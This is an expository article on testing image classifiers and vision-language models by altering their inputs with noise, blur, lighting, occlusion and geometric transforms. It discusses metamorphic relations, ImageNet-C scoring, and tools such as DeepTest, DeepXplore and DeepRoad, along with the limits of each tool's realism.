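# Testing deep networks by altering their raw inputs

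## How an altered input becomes a test

A deep neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples. To build one that tells cats from dogs, developers choose a structure with millions of adjustable numbers and run a training procedure that tunes those numbers until the program's answers match the labels on a large set of pictures. Because nobody writes rules for telling the animals apart, there are none to check for mistakes, so testers mostly have to run the network on inputs and examine its outputs.

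One such method starts with a picture that the trained network labels correctly. The tester changes some of the raw pixel values, for example by adding noise, covering a patch, brightening the scene or rotating it a few degrees, and runs the network again. If the label changes but the content of the picture has not, the tester has found an error. The method needs no new photographs, and it has exposed errors in networks that score very well on ordinary tests. Critics have long objected that many of the altered pictures don't resemble anything the network would encounter in use, and that changing pixels leaves most of the meaningful variation in the world untested.

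Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A classifier takes a grid of pixel values, passes it through layers of arithmetic and produces one score for each label on a fixed list. The label with the highest score is its answer. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) describes training as learning decision boundaries. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in a 784-dimensional space, which the network divides into regions, one for each label. A perturbation, meaning the difference between the altered image and the original, moves the point. Testers look for perturbations that move it across a boundary when the label should stay the same.

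### Why a good test score is not enough

Developers usually test a classifier by measuring its accuracy on held-out data. They split a labelled collection, train the network on one part and test it on another. This helps catch a network that has merely memorised its examples. But the held-out pictures come from the same collection as the training pictures, so they share the same typical framing, lighting and subjects.

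*Fast and Useful* (2026) gives measurements that show how much a classifier's accuracy can depend on the test images. A ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, was trained on the 1.28 million photographs of ImageNet and got 76.7% of ImageNet's validation images right. It got 65.2% right on ImageNet-V2, a set of newer photographs gathered to resemble the originals. Its accuracy was 24.4% on sketches of the same kinds of object, 25.4% on artistic and other renditions, and only 2.5% on ImageNet-A. The ImageNet-A result exaggerates the problem, because the makers of that set picked photographs that a ResNet-50 had got wrong. The 11.5-point drop on ImageNet-V2 is harder to dismiss.

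Part of the reason is that training rewards whatever works on the training data. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, point out that a network may rely on shortcuts such as background, lighting, pose or an object that often appears alongside the right one. A shortcut works just as well on held-out pictures from the same source, so accuracy on them does not reveal it.

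Language models have a similar gap between the average and the individual case. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on easy questions in families of four close variants. The best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they tried each variant four times, they got all 16 answers in a family right only 85.8% of the time on average. Some drop is expected with 16 chances to make a mistake. But if errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get only about 61% of families entirely right, so the errors evidently cluster on particular questions, which the overall percentage does not identify.

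### A program that never refuses

Ordinary software often has preconditions, which an input must meet before the program will process it. For example, a function that computes real square roots can raise an error when it receives a negative number. A network usually checks only the shape of its input, meaning the number of pixels and colour channels. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) gives the example of an animal classifier that receives a picture of a car. The classifier returns the name of an animal. The network is working normally, because it has a score for each animal and none for "something else", so the highest score always belongs to an animal.

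Conventional fuzzing feeds a program randomly altered inputs, and the program rejects many of the invalid ones in an early check. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018) note in *DeepHunter* that an image fuzzer has to filter out invalid inputs itself. Otherwise it can turn a photograph into static and count the network's arbitrary label for it as an error.

### The oracle problem

To call an answer wrong, a tester needs to know the right one. Software engineers call the source of this judgement an oracle, which Barr, Harman and colleagues define in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. A line of algebra can serve as the oracle for a program that squares numbers, but there is no such formula for recognising dogs, which is why networks are trained to do it. A person therefore has to judge each picture, which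 is slow and expensive compared with generating new pictures automatically.

A way around this difficulty existed long before current deep networks. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) considers a program that finds the shortest route between two points on a map of two-way roads. On a large map, it is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest. But the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A, so the tester can run the program in both directions and compare the results. If the two distances differ, the program has a bug, even though the tester still doesn't know the true distance, but matching distances may both be wrong.

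*From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) describes the general pattern. The tester transforms a source input into a follow-up input and states how the two outputs should be related. This statement is called a metamorphic relation, and one relation can check any number of inputs without new labels. For image classifiers, the usual relation is that a small change to the picture should not change the label. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) found that most testing techniques of the time relied on the same assumption, that inputs people regard as similar should produce similar outputs.

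Arif and colleagues turn the relation into a score. Let $D$ be a set of labelled images $(x_i, y_i)$, $M$ the network, and $\pi_\sigma$ a change of a given kind and strength $\sigma$, such as a rotation of up to ten degrees. The robustness of the network to that change is

$$r_\sigma = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\left[M(\pi_\sigma(x_i)) = y_i\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the network still gives the original label and 0 if it does not. At strength zero this is ordinary accuracy. The score at higher strengths shows how fast accuracy falls as the change grows.

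The formula carries the label $y_i$ over from the original image to the altered one, which assumes that people would give both images the same label. That assumption can be wrong, whereas the equality of the two distances on two-way roads is a mathematical fact. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) treats any deviation after a meaning-preserving change as a fault, which is correct if the change did preserve the meaning. Terragni's group ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models and examined 937 of the apparent failures by hand. Only about 62% were real. In other cases, the transformation had changed the meaning of the sentence, or the two answers differed but were both acceptable.

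### One image, from seed to failure

The seed is the picture the tester starts from, along with its known correct label. One example is a handwritten 9 from an experiment in *DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018), which used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of digits.

The tool DLFuzz first runs the network on the seed image and records its answer, 9, and the digits with the next-highest scores. It then calculates how a slight change in each pixel would lower the score for 9 and raise the scores for those other digits. It adds a little of that change to the image, runs the network on the result and measures how much the new image differs from the seed. If the answer is still 9, the tool alters the image again, up to a set number of rounds. In this case the answer became 4, so the tool stopped and added the altered image to its set of failures. To a human reader,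 the image was still plainly a 9, and the change was not visible.

DLFuzz compares the network's answers before and after the change and never consults the true label. A disagreement therefore proves that one of the two answers is wrong, but not which one. A network that misread the seed and then read the altered copy correctly would also be flagged. Riccio and Tonella describe the more common arrangement, in which the tester uses only seeds with known labels that the network already gets right. A changed answer then means that the network misread the altered image, provided that the image still deserves its old label. This condition seems to have held for DLFuzz, since Guo and colleagues looked through all 366 of the failures it had generated and found no image that had turned into something else. These perturbations were very small, however, so the result is little evidence about larger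 ones.

### Three ways to make a test input

A test generator is a program that produces new test inputs, usually ones that the network gets wrong. Riccio and Tonella sort test generators into three families by what they alter. Raw input manipulation, used by DLFuzz, changes the seed's pixel values directly, without a model of what the picture contains. Generative tools use a second network, trained to produce images of the right kind from a short list of numbers that specifies a point in its latent space. Altering those numbers can yield a different but natural-looking picture. The third family uses a hand-built model of the domain. DeepJanus, for instance, represents a handwritten digit as a set of adjustable curves, bends the curves and redraws the digit. Raw input manipulation is the easiest to set up because the tester needs neither a good generative network nor a good description of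 the domain, but it can only produce pictures close to the seeds.

### Valid, realistic, label-preserving, in-distribution

An altered image can be a bad test in several ways, which writers on the subject often confuse with one another. Four terms distinguish them.

An input is valid if a person who knows the domain can confidently give it a label from that domain. It is realistic if it could plausibly arise where the network is used. It is label-preserving if it has the same correct label as the seed. It is in-distribution if it is statistically similar to the training data. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines the opposite condition, distribution shift, as a difference between the distributions of the training and test data. That definition applies to whole collections, but testers extend it to single images by asking how unusual an image would be among the training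 images.

Suppose a tool edits a photograph of a dog to make its fur bright green. People still see a dog, so the picture is valid and keeps its label, but it is unrealistic because a camera is unlikely to capture such a dog. Riccio and Tonella also use a digitally modified dog to distinguish validity from realism.

Closing the lower curve of a handwritten 5 can turn it into a convincing 6. The result is valid, realistic and similar to the training data, but its correct label is now 6. A tool that keeps the seed's label will record a failure when the network correctly answers 6. In Riccio and Tonella's experiments, where every digit seed was a 5, one generative tool produced a house number that human assessors read as a 1.

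People can easily read an MNIST digit with faint noise on its background, but the image is statistically out of distribution because the training images all have plain black backgrounds. Automated validity checks, which in practice measure similarity to the training data, rejected many such digits that people accepted. The same checks accepted some ImageNet pictures in which people could find no real object. Those pictures were in-distribution but invalid, because their edges and textures resembled those of the training photographs but were combined into an incoherent patchwork.

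An input can also be realistic but invalid. If a park uses an animal classifier with a roadside camera, the classifier will receive pictures of passing cars, and none of its labels will be correct for them.

An altered input can keep its correct label only if it is valid, since a picture that nobody can label has no correct label. Whether the label is preserved also depends on the task. Chen, Weissl and Stocco call a feature task-irrelevant if changing it never alters the correct answer, as with the shape of the eyebrows for a program that detects glasses. Darkening a tomato may leave the correct label unchanged when a network is tested on recognising vegetables, but change it when the network is tested on recognising ripe ones.

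### Could an attacker cause it, or will it happen anyway?

How much an unrealistic test matters depends on whether the tester is checking if an attacker could cause a failure (security testing) or if the failure will happen in normal use (functional testing).

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the security question mathematically, using the adversarial example. Given a classifier $f$, an input $x$ with true label $y$, and a limit $\epsilon$ on the size of the change, an adversarial example is an input $x'$ with $\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon$ and $f(x') \ne y$. One such point is enough, even if random noise would almost never land on it, because an attacker who can alter the image will search for it. The functional question is what share of all the inputs it receives in service the network will get wrong. A failure that only a deliberate calculation can find may add practically nothing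 to that share.

Riccio and Tonella consider raw input manipulation more relevant to security than to functional testing, since comparable corruption is hard to observe in the field unless the camera is faulty. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) likewise holds that small computed perturbations rarely correspond to realistic failures. This judgement fits computed noise better than it fits raw input manipulation as a whole. DeepHunter, which Xie and colleagues built to examine how networks function, changes an image's brightness, contrast and blur, and also shifts and rotates it. Cameras do meet all of these conditions. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) recalls a fatal Tesla crash in which the system missed a white truck because of the bright sky.

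Even a realistic change does not by itself answer the functional question. A tool that searches for failures selects pictures because the network fails on them, so even a thousand such pictures cannot be used to estimate how common the failures are. Applying one fixed change to every seed, as Arif and colleagues do for their score, gives a failure rate, but only for that change. To turn that rate into a forecast, the tester also needs to know how often the network will face the condition in service, and that information has to come from the place where the network will be used.

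## Choosing the change: noise, occlusion and transformations

A tester who wants to know how fog affects a network's output must first decide how fog changes pixel values. Every operator, a rule that turns a seed into an altered image, requires a similar decision. An operator has a formula and one or more settings for its strength. It usually simulates a real condition, such as a dim room or a dirty lens, but often leaves an artifact, a visible trace that the real condition would not produce. If the network fails on the altered image, the artifact may be the cause.

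In the formulas here, $x$ is the value of a pixel in the seed and $x'$ is its value after the change. Values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, though image files usually store them as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A colour picture has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. When a formula gives a result below 0 or above 1, the program replaces it with the nearer limit, a step called clipping.

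### Noise

Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to every pixel:

$$x' = x + \sigma n, \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

The setting $\sigma$ controls the strength of the noise. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) uses values of 0.02, 0.06 and 0.10. At 0.10, a pixel typically changes by around 25 of the 255 levels. In real images, this kind of noise can appear in low light, according to *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019).

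Shot noise has a more specific physical cause. A camera sensor counts particles of light, and the count fluctuates at random, which matters most when there are few of them. The usual formula draws from a Poisson distribution, the standard model for such counts:

$$x' = \frac{\mathrm{Poisson}(\lambda x)}{\lambda}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is roughly the number of particles that a white pixel collects, so a lower value gives more noise. Saxena and colleagues list settings of 25, 10 and 5. If these settings correspond to $\lambda$, their mildest shot noise changes a mid-grey pixel by about 0.14, more than their strongest Gaussian noise does. Labels such as "low" and "high" therefore rank settings only within one operator.

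Speckle noise, $x' = x + \sigma x n$, grows with the brightness of the pixel and leaves black areas unchanged. Salt-and-pepper noise turns a small share of the pixels black or white, from 1% to 8% in *VLM-RobustBench*. Hendrycks and Dietterich use a colour version called impulse noise, which they say can be caused by bit errors (corrupted digital data).

Synthetic noise is typically unrealistic because each pixel varies independently of its neighbours. A real camera combines readings from neighbouring sensor elements, smooths the picture and compresses it, so the noise in a saved photograph tends to form small blotches. Mild noise seldom changes the correct label of a large object, but it can completely obscure a distant road sign.

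### Blur and compression

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it:

$$x'(i,j) = \sum_{u,v} k(u,v)\, x(i-u,\, j-v), \qquad \sum_{u,v} k(u,v) = 1.$$

The grid of weights $k$ is called the kernel, and its shape determines the kind of blur. A disc imitates an out-of-focus lens, and a short line imitates a moving camera. In *VLM-RobustBench* the disc has a radius of 1, 3 or 5 pixels, and the motion kernel is 5, 9 or 15 pixels wide. Zoom blur averages several slightly enlarged copies of the picture, which produces the streaks that appear when a camera moves rapidly towards an object.

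These operators usually apply the same blur to the whole image, whereas real blur depends on the scene. A badly focused camera may blur a face and leave the wall behind it sharp, and a passing car blurs while the parked cars next to it stay sharp. Glass blur, which imitates the view through a frosted window, shuffles nearby pixels as well as smoothing them, so it scrambles fine detail in a way that lens blur does not.

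JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns and rounds the amount of each pattern. Lower quality settings round more coarsely, leaving visible block edges and faint ripples around sharp outlines. Saxena and colleagues use qualities of 80, 50 and 20. Cameras and websites use the same procedure, so real files contain the same flaws, which arguably makes JPEG compression the most realistic operator here. Pixelation, which shrinks the picture and enlarges it again, similarly reproduces what happens when somebody stretches a low-resolution image to fill a screen.

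### ImageNet-C: fifteen corruptions at five strengths

Researchers who choose their own corruptions can, deliberately or not, pick ones their network handles well. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C to prevent this. They applied 15 types of corruption at five severities to ImageNet's validation photographs, producing 75 altered versions of the set that anyone can download. The noise group contains Gaussian, shot and impulse noise; the blur group contains defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur; and the weather group contains snow, frost, fog and brightness. The digital group contains contrast, pixelation, JPEG compression and elastic distortion, which stretches or squeezes small regions of the picture. They name no camera fault that would cause elastic distortion, and none is obvious.

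They saved all of these pictures as lightly compressed JPEGs, so the results for Gaussian noise also include a small effect from compression.

The quantity they want to estimate is the average accuracy of a classifier $f$ over a set of corruptions $C$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the source of ordinary labelled images and each corruption $c$ should count according to how often it occurs in the world. Adversarial testing looks instead for the worst case within a small limit. In practice, ImageNet-C gives every corruption type equal weight, so its average is not tuned to any particular camera or place.

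To combine the results, Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each network with AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the share of images that network $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error is

$$CE^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. The mean of these ratios over all 15 corruption types, written as a percentage, is the mean corruption error (mCE). AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and a lower score is better.

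ResNet-50 scored 76.7, which looks like substantial progress. But a network that makes fewer mistakes on clean photographs will usually make fewer on corrupted ones as well. A second measure therefore subtracts the clean error first:

$$\text{Relative } CE^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}.$$

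By this measure ResNet-50 scored 105.0, so corruption reduced its accuracy slightly more than it reduced AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet-50. The comparison slightly favors AlexNet, which already got 43.5% of the clean photographs wrong and so had less accuracy to lose. Still, the measures can distinguish networks that perform similarly on clean photographs. ResNeXt-50, a related design, had nearly the same clean error as ResNet-50 (22.9% against 23.9%) but an mCE of 68.2 and a relative score of 88.6.

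Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train networks on the benchmark's corruptions, because doing so would make the results uninformative. They supply four others for use during development: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, changes in saturation, and spatter, which imitates rain or mud on a lens. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that the benchmark's 15 types leave out occlusions, translations and rotations, which are also common.

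### The corruption suites of 2025 and 2026

Testers still use the ImageNet-C format, now often on vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in text. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes Bench-C, which applies one corruption at a time at five severities. Its makers started with 4,000 multiple-choice questions from six existing benchmarks and favoured those whose answers varied as the corruption grew. This selection makes Bench-C sensitive to differences between models, but it also makes failure rates higher than they would be on a random sample of questions.

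*VLM-RobustBench* is broader, with 42 corruptions at three strengths and seven changes that are either on or off, such as mirroring. Saxena and colleagues ran its 133 settings on 11 open-weight models of 4 to 30 billion parameters. Their main averages cover the nine models that answer directly, without a long chain of reasoning. On MMBench, a set of questions that mostly require looking at the picture, cutting the brightness to a tenth lowered accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points, while the mildest glass blur, which would hardly trouble a person, lowered it by 8.1. Enlarging the picture by interpolation, at the strongest setting, lowered accuracy by as much as 34 points for some models. In 30% of the pairings of model and corruption, a stronger setting did less damage than a weaker one.

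The models cut a picture into small square patches before processing it. Saxena and colleagues suspect that glass blur and interpolation disturb the pattern of pixels inside each patch, while darkening leaves it intact. They did not test this explanation directly. Whatever the cause, a tester cannot assume a network that passes at a severe setting will also pass at a mild one.

Some of Saxena and colleagues' other results are harder to interpret. Turning the pictures upside down lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points, and inverting the colours lowered them by 10.1. They treat these losses as signs of fragility, but they kept the original questions and answers. If a question is about which object is on top or what colour a car is, the correct answer changes with the picture, and a model that describes the altered picture accurately would be marked wrong.

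A small loss can also mislead. On MMMU-Pro, a set of harder questions that call for reasoning, taking the picture away altogether lowered accuracy by only 11.9 points on average, compared with 46.7 on MMBench. A model that ignores the picture will look robust to any change in it. Saxena and colleagues therefore divide the loss from a corruption by the loss from removing the picture:

$$RCE = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{corrupted}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{no image}}} \times 100\%.$$

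At 100%, the corrupted picture helps the model no more than having no picture. One small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, averaged −6.8% on MMMU-Pro, so it did slightly better with corrupted pictures than with clean ones, probably because it made little use of pictures, even clean ones.

Blur and noise are also no longer new to the networks. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found pictures with corruptions like ImageNet-C's in LAION, a huge collection of web images on which many models train. A good score on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect training on similar pictures. Their replacement uses six distortions designed to be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another alters the brightness of its squares in a checkerboard pattern. They also showed distorted pictures to 19 people in a laboratory, collecting 11,400 answers, and found that the best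 models matched or beat the best people.

LAION-C gives up realism for novelty, which suits researchers studying how a network handles unfamiliar inputs. It is less useful to a company about to install a camera, because some of the camera's pictures will be blurred, and the network must handle them whether or not it has seen blur before.

In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) catalogued 38 kinds of change from the literature and kept 32. They set the strengths by eye, increasing each change until they could no longer understand the scene, stepping back one level, and dividing the range below that into five. This gives all the changes a common reference point in human vision. But a person may still understand a road scene after the lane marking has disappeared, and the network may need that marking to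 steer correctly.

### Light

The simplest lighting change adds the same number to every pixel, $x' = x + \beta$. Multiplying every pixel by the same number, $x' = \alpha x$ with $\alpha > 1$, increases the differences between pixels and so raises the contrast. DeepTest (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017), a tool for testing self-driving networks, uses both changes, with $\beta$ from 10 to 100 and $\alpha$ from 1.2 to 3.0 on pixel values from 0 to 255. Multiplication also makes the picture brighter. To change only the contrast, a program can stretch the values around their mean $m$ with $x' = m + \alpha(x - m)$.

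Clipping is the main artifact. At $\alpha = 3$, every pixel above 85 becomes white, which erases any detail in those areas. A white truck against a bright sky could vanish completely, and failing to detect it would hardly be evidence of a fault in the network.

Adding a constant to an image also differs from adding light to the scene. Doubling the brightness of the lamps in a room doubles the light that every surface reflects, so a black surface stays nearly black. Computing $x + \beta$ turns black into grey, which looks more like haze. Darkening a daytime photograph does not produce a night scene, because the result keeps the daytime shadows and lacks headlights and sensor noise.

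### Occlusion, and images that a camera could produce

To cover part of a picture, a program marks the covered pixels with a mask $m$, equal to 1 where something blocks the view and 0 elsewhere, and fills them with a colour $q$:

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,q.$$

In *VLM-RobustBench*, a randomly placed block covers 5%, 15% or 25% of the image area. Whether the label is still correct depends on what the block hides. A block over the grass beside a dog doesn't affect the label, but a block of the same size could hide a small bird completely.

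*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) uses a search procedure to choose the change, within rules meant to keep the pictures realistic. The tool looks for inputs on which several networks with the same task disagree. In each round, it calculates a grid of numbers $G$, one per pixel, which shows how to alter the picture to make the networks' answers differ more. Without restrictions, this would produce fine computed noise. Pei and colleagues state that generated images should be "physically producible by a camera", so they restrict $G$ in one of three ways.

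The lighting rule brightens or darkens every pixel by the same amount, depending on the sign of the average of $G$. A second rule simulates something blocking part of the camera by applying $G$ only inside one rectangle, which the tool can place anywhere. The third simulates dirt on the lens by selecting many tiny square patches, which the tool can only darken.

Under the lighting rule, a driving network correctly chose to turn left on one picture but chose to turn right, into a guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. Pei and colleagues also ran the tool with this rule on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and found between 1,969 and 1,996 disagreements for each of three classifiers. The rule requires the change to be uniform but limits its size only by the range of pixel values, so the tool can keep brightening or darkening a picture until much of it is nearly white or black. The counts therefore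 do not show how many disagreements would occur under modest changes in light.

The other two rules allow pictures that cameras would rarely produce. Inside the rectangle, DeepXplore adds a computed pattern to the existing image. A sticker could carry such a pattern, but a leaf or a finger would not. Real dirt on a lens is too close to be in focus, so it appears as a soft, dim smudge, while DeepXplore draws dark squares with sharp edges. The rectangle can also land on the one stroke that distinguishes an 8 from a 3. There is little evidence for these rules, because Pei and colleagues used them only for a set of example pictures and ran their other image experiments with the lighting rule alone.

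### Moving the pixels

Translation, scaling, shearing and rotation are all affine transformations, which keep straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel. Each moves the point at column $u$ and row $v$ to a new position given by a matrix $M$:

$$\begin{bmatrix} u' \\ v' \end{bmatrix} = M \begin{bmatrix} u \\ v \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The four matrices, as Tian and colleagues list them, are

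$$
M_{\text{translate}} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & t_x \\ 0 & 1 & t_y \end{bmatrix}, \quad
M_{\text{scale}} = \begin{bmatrix} s_x & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & s_y & 0 \end{bmatrix},
$$

$$
M_{\text{shear}} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & s_x & 0 \\ s_y & 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad
M_{\text{rotate}} = \begin{bmatrix} \cos q & -\sin q & 0 \\ \sin q & \cos q & 0 \end{bmatrix}.
$$

In the translation matrix, $t_x$ and $t_y$ are distances in pixels. The scale and shear factors $s_x$ and $s_y$ control stretching and slanting, and $q$ is the angle of rotation. DeepTest moves images by 10 to 100 pixels in each direction, enlarges them by factors of 1.5 to 6, shears them horizontally by factors of −0.1 to −1.0 and rotates them by 3 to 30 degrees. Tian and colleagues meant these changes to represent different camera angles and movements of objects.

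Shifting or rotating a picture creates an artifact by leaving part of the frame empty. If a program shifts a picture 100 pixels to the right, the 100 columns on the left have no content. Most programs fill them with black, though some repeat the edge pixels or mirror the picture. Rotation empties the corners. Turning a square picture about its centre leaves about 2.5% of the frame empty at 3 degrees and 15% at 30 degrees. Black triangles in the corners are a strong signal that no camera produces, and a network may react to them instead of the tilt. Enlargement avoids empty borders but discards the edges of the scene. If the frame keeps its size, enlarging by a factor of 6 leaves only a thirty-sixth of the original picture.

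Interpolation leaves a less obvious trace. To fill each pixel of the new picture, the program calculates which point of the old picture it came from, and that point usually falls between pixels. A common method, bilinear interpolation, takes a weighted average of the four nearest ones:

$$x' = (1-a)(1-b)\,x_{00} + a(1-b)\,x_{10} + (1-a)b\,x_{01} + ab\,x_{11},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the horizontal and vertical distances from the first of the four pixels, as fractions of a pixel. Suppose a black area meets a white one and the program shifts the picture by half a pixel. The sharp edge now has a grey pixel in the middle. Rotation does this all over the picture, so the tester has blurred it slightly as well as turning it. Given how badly resampling affected the models in *VLM-RobustBench*, this side effect deserves its own check. A tester can rotate the picture and then rotate it back, which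 restores the angle but keeps the blur, and see whether the network still fails.

Networks can also be sensitive to very small transformations. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-P, a companion to ImageNet-C, from short sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame. When the scale changed, the top answer of ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, differed between adjacent frames 15.6% of the time.

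Affine transformations treat the scene as a flat sheet. When a real camera moves sideways, nearby objects shift more than distant ones and hidden parts of the background come into view. No $2 \times 3$ matrix can reproduce these effects. The risk that a transformation changes the correct label depends heavily on the task. A dog is still a dog wherever it appears in the frame, but moving a road sideways changes where the lane is and perhaps which way the car should steer. Lambertenghi and colleagues rejected shearing, rotation and reflection because they judged that these could make it impossible even for a person to give a valid driving command.

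### DeepTest: weather filters and a tolerance for steering

DeepTest also includes rain and fog, which Tian and colleagues made by combining Adobe Photoshop filters. They tested three networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which had placed second, third and sixth in a public contest run by the education company Udacity. Each network receives pictures of the road and returns a steering angle between −25 and 25 degrees, which the program rescales to between −1 and 1.

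A steering angle is a continuous number, and a car can follow the same road safely at slightly different angles. If the tester demanded exactly the same angle before and after the change, almost every picture would count as a failure. Tian and colleagues accept the answer on an altered picture if

$$(\hat\theta_i - \theta_{ti})^2 \le \lambda \, MSE_{\text{orig}},$$

where $\hat\theta_i$ is the angle that the human driver chose, $\theta_{ti}$ is the network's angle on the altered picture, and $MSE_{\text{orig}}$ is the network's mean squared error on the original pictures. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the tolerance. For Chauffeur, whose error was 0.06, setting $\lambda = 5$ allows a deviation of $\sqrt{0.3} \approx 0.55$ on the rescaled range, or about 14 degrees. So the failures that DeepTest reports at this setting are large. The rule has the odd consequence that a less accurate network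 gets a more lenient test.

Some changes, such as a large rotation, really do alter the correct angle. To exclude them, DeepTest keeps a simple transformation only if the network's average error on the altered pictures stays close to its error on the originals:

$$|MSE_{(trans,\,param)} - MSE_{\text{orig}}| \le \epsilon.$$

This filter removes many false alarms, but it can also remove evidence of a serious weakness, because it does not take into account why the error rose. If a network handled a harmless change badly on most pictures, the average error would rise and DeepTest would discard the change. Tian and colleagues do not apply the filter to rain, fog or combinations of transformations.

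With $\lambda = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.03$, DeepTest reported 6,339 errors. Fog caused 4,448 of them, rain 741, the simple transformations 330 and combinations 820. Rambo's failures in fog account for 4,112 errors, or 65% of the total. The count depends on the tolerance. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 cuts the number of errors caused by simple transformations from 23,391 to 3. Fog errors fall less sharply, from 9,018 to 2,801, so many of them were very large.

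Tian and colleagues judged 130 of the reported errors, only 2%, to be false alarms because the network's steering was safe. But they were judging the steering, so a picture could pass without looking like real fog. They acknowledge that the rain and fog pictures may not be exactly reproducible in reality, where the position of the sun and the size of the drops vary. They also retrained Epoch with some of the altered pictures, and its error on other foggy pictures fell from 0.18 to 0.10. Since the same filter made both sets, Epoch may have learned to handle the filter but not necessarily real fog.

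### DeepRoad's objection

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, argue that DeepTest's pictures are too unrealistic for its results to be trusted. Its rain consists of lines drawn over a dry scene, whereas real rain wets the camera and usually blurs the view. Its fog looks like a dimmed photograph mixed with scrambled smoke. They add that driving cameras rarely capture scenes that look like affine-transformed images. They say it is hard to tell whether the network or the test is at fault when a network fails on such a picture.

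The physics of fog supports them. Fog hides distant objects more than near ones, and a standard model of this is

$$x' = x\,e^{-\kappa d} + A\,(1 - e^{-\kappa d}),$$

where $d$ is the distance to the object, $\kappa$ is the density of the fog and $A$ is its brightness. A photograph contains no record of $d$. A simple filter therefore has to lay the same fog, or a random cloud of it, over near and far objects alike. Snow is even harder to imitate with a filter, because it settles differently on roads and trees.

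Zhang and colleagues replaced the filters with a learned translator called UNIT. It encodes a sunny picture as a point in a latent space shared by sunny and snowy pictures, then decodes that point as a snowy picture. During training, another network learns to distinguish translated pictures from real ones, which pushes UNIT to make its translations convincing. UNIT also learns to translate a picture to snow and back with little loss, which encourages it to preserve the road. It doesn't need matched pairs of pictures showing the same road in both conditions. Zhang and colleagues trained it on Udacity's sunny footage and 1,000 frames from a YouTube video of heavy snow, and did the same with 1,000 frames of hard rain.

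They then compared the steering angles for each original and its translation, and counted a failure when the two differed by more than a fixed bound. The number of failures varied widely among three networks from the Udacity contest. With snow and a bound of 10 degrees, Autumn failed on 11,635 frames, Chauffeur on 4,839 and Rwightman on 334. With rain, Autumn failed on 5,279 frames at a bound of 10 degrees and on the same number at 40, so the angles differed by more than 40 degrees in every failure.

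Errors that large suggest a breakdown, not just difficulty seeing a wet road. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn suffers because it does not use information from earlier frames the way Chauffeur does. Another possible explanation is that Autumn steers from optical flow, an estimate of how the pixels move between frames, rather than directly from the picture. If UNIT translates each frame separately, its rain texture may flicker between frames, and Autumn could treat the flicker as motion. *PerturbationDrive* (2026), a framework for testing driver assistance systems, addresses this sort of problem by keeping its rain, snow, smoke and glare consistent across frames.

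DeepRoad's pictures look better than DeepTest's in the published examples, but Zhang and colleagues offer no other evidence of realism. They also removed frames showing windscreen wipers before training the rain translator, although wipers may appear in a driving camera's view when it rains. They did not run both tools' pictures through the same network with the same tolerance, so it is unclear how many of DeepTest's failures were due to poorly rendered rain and fog.

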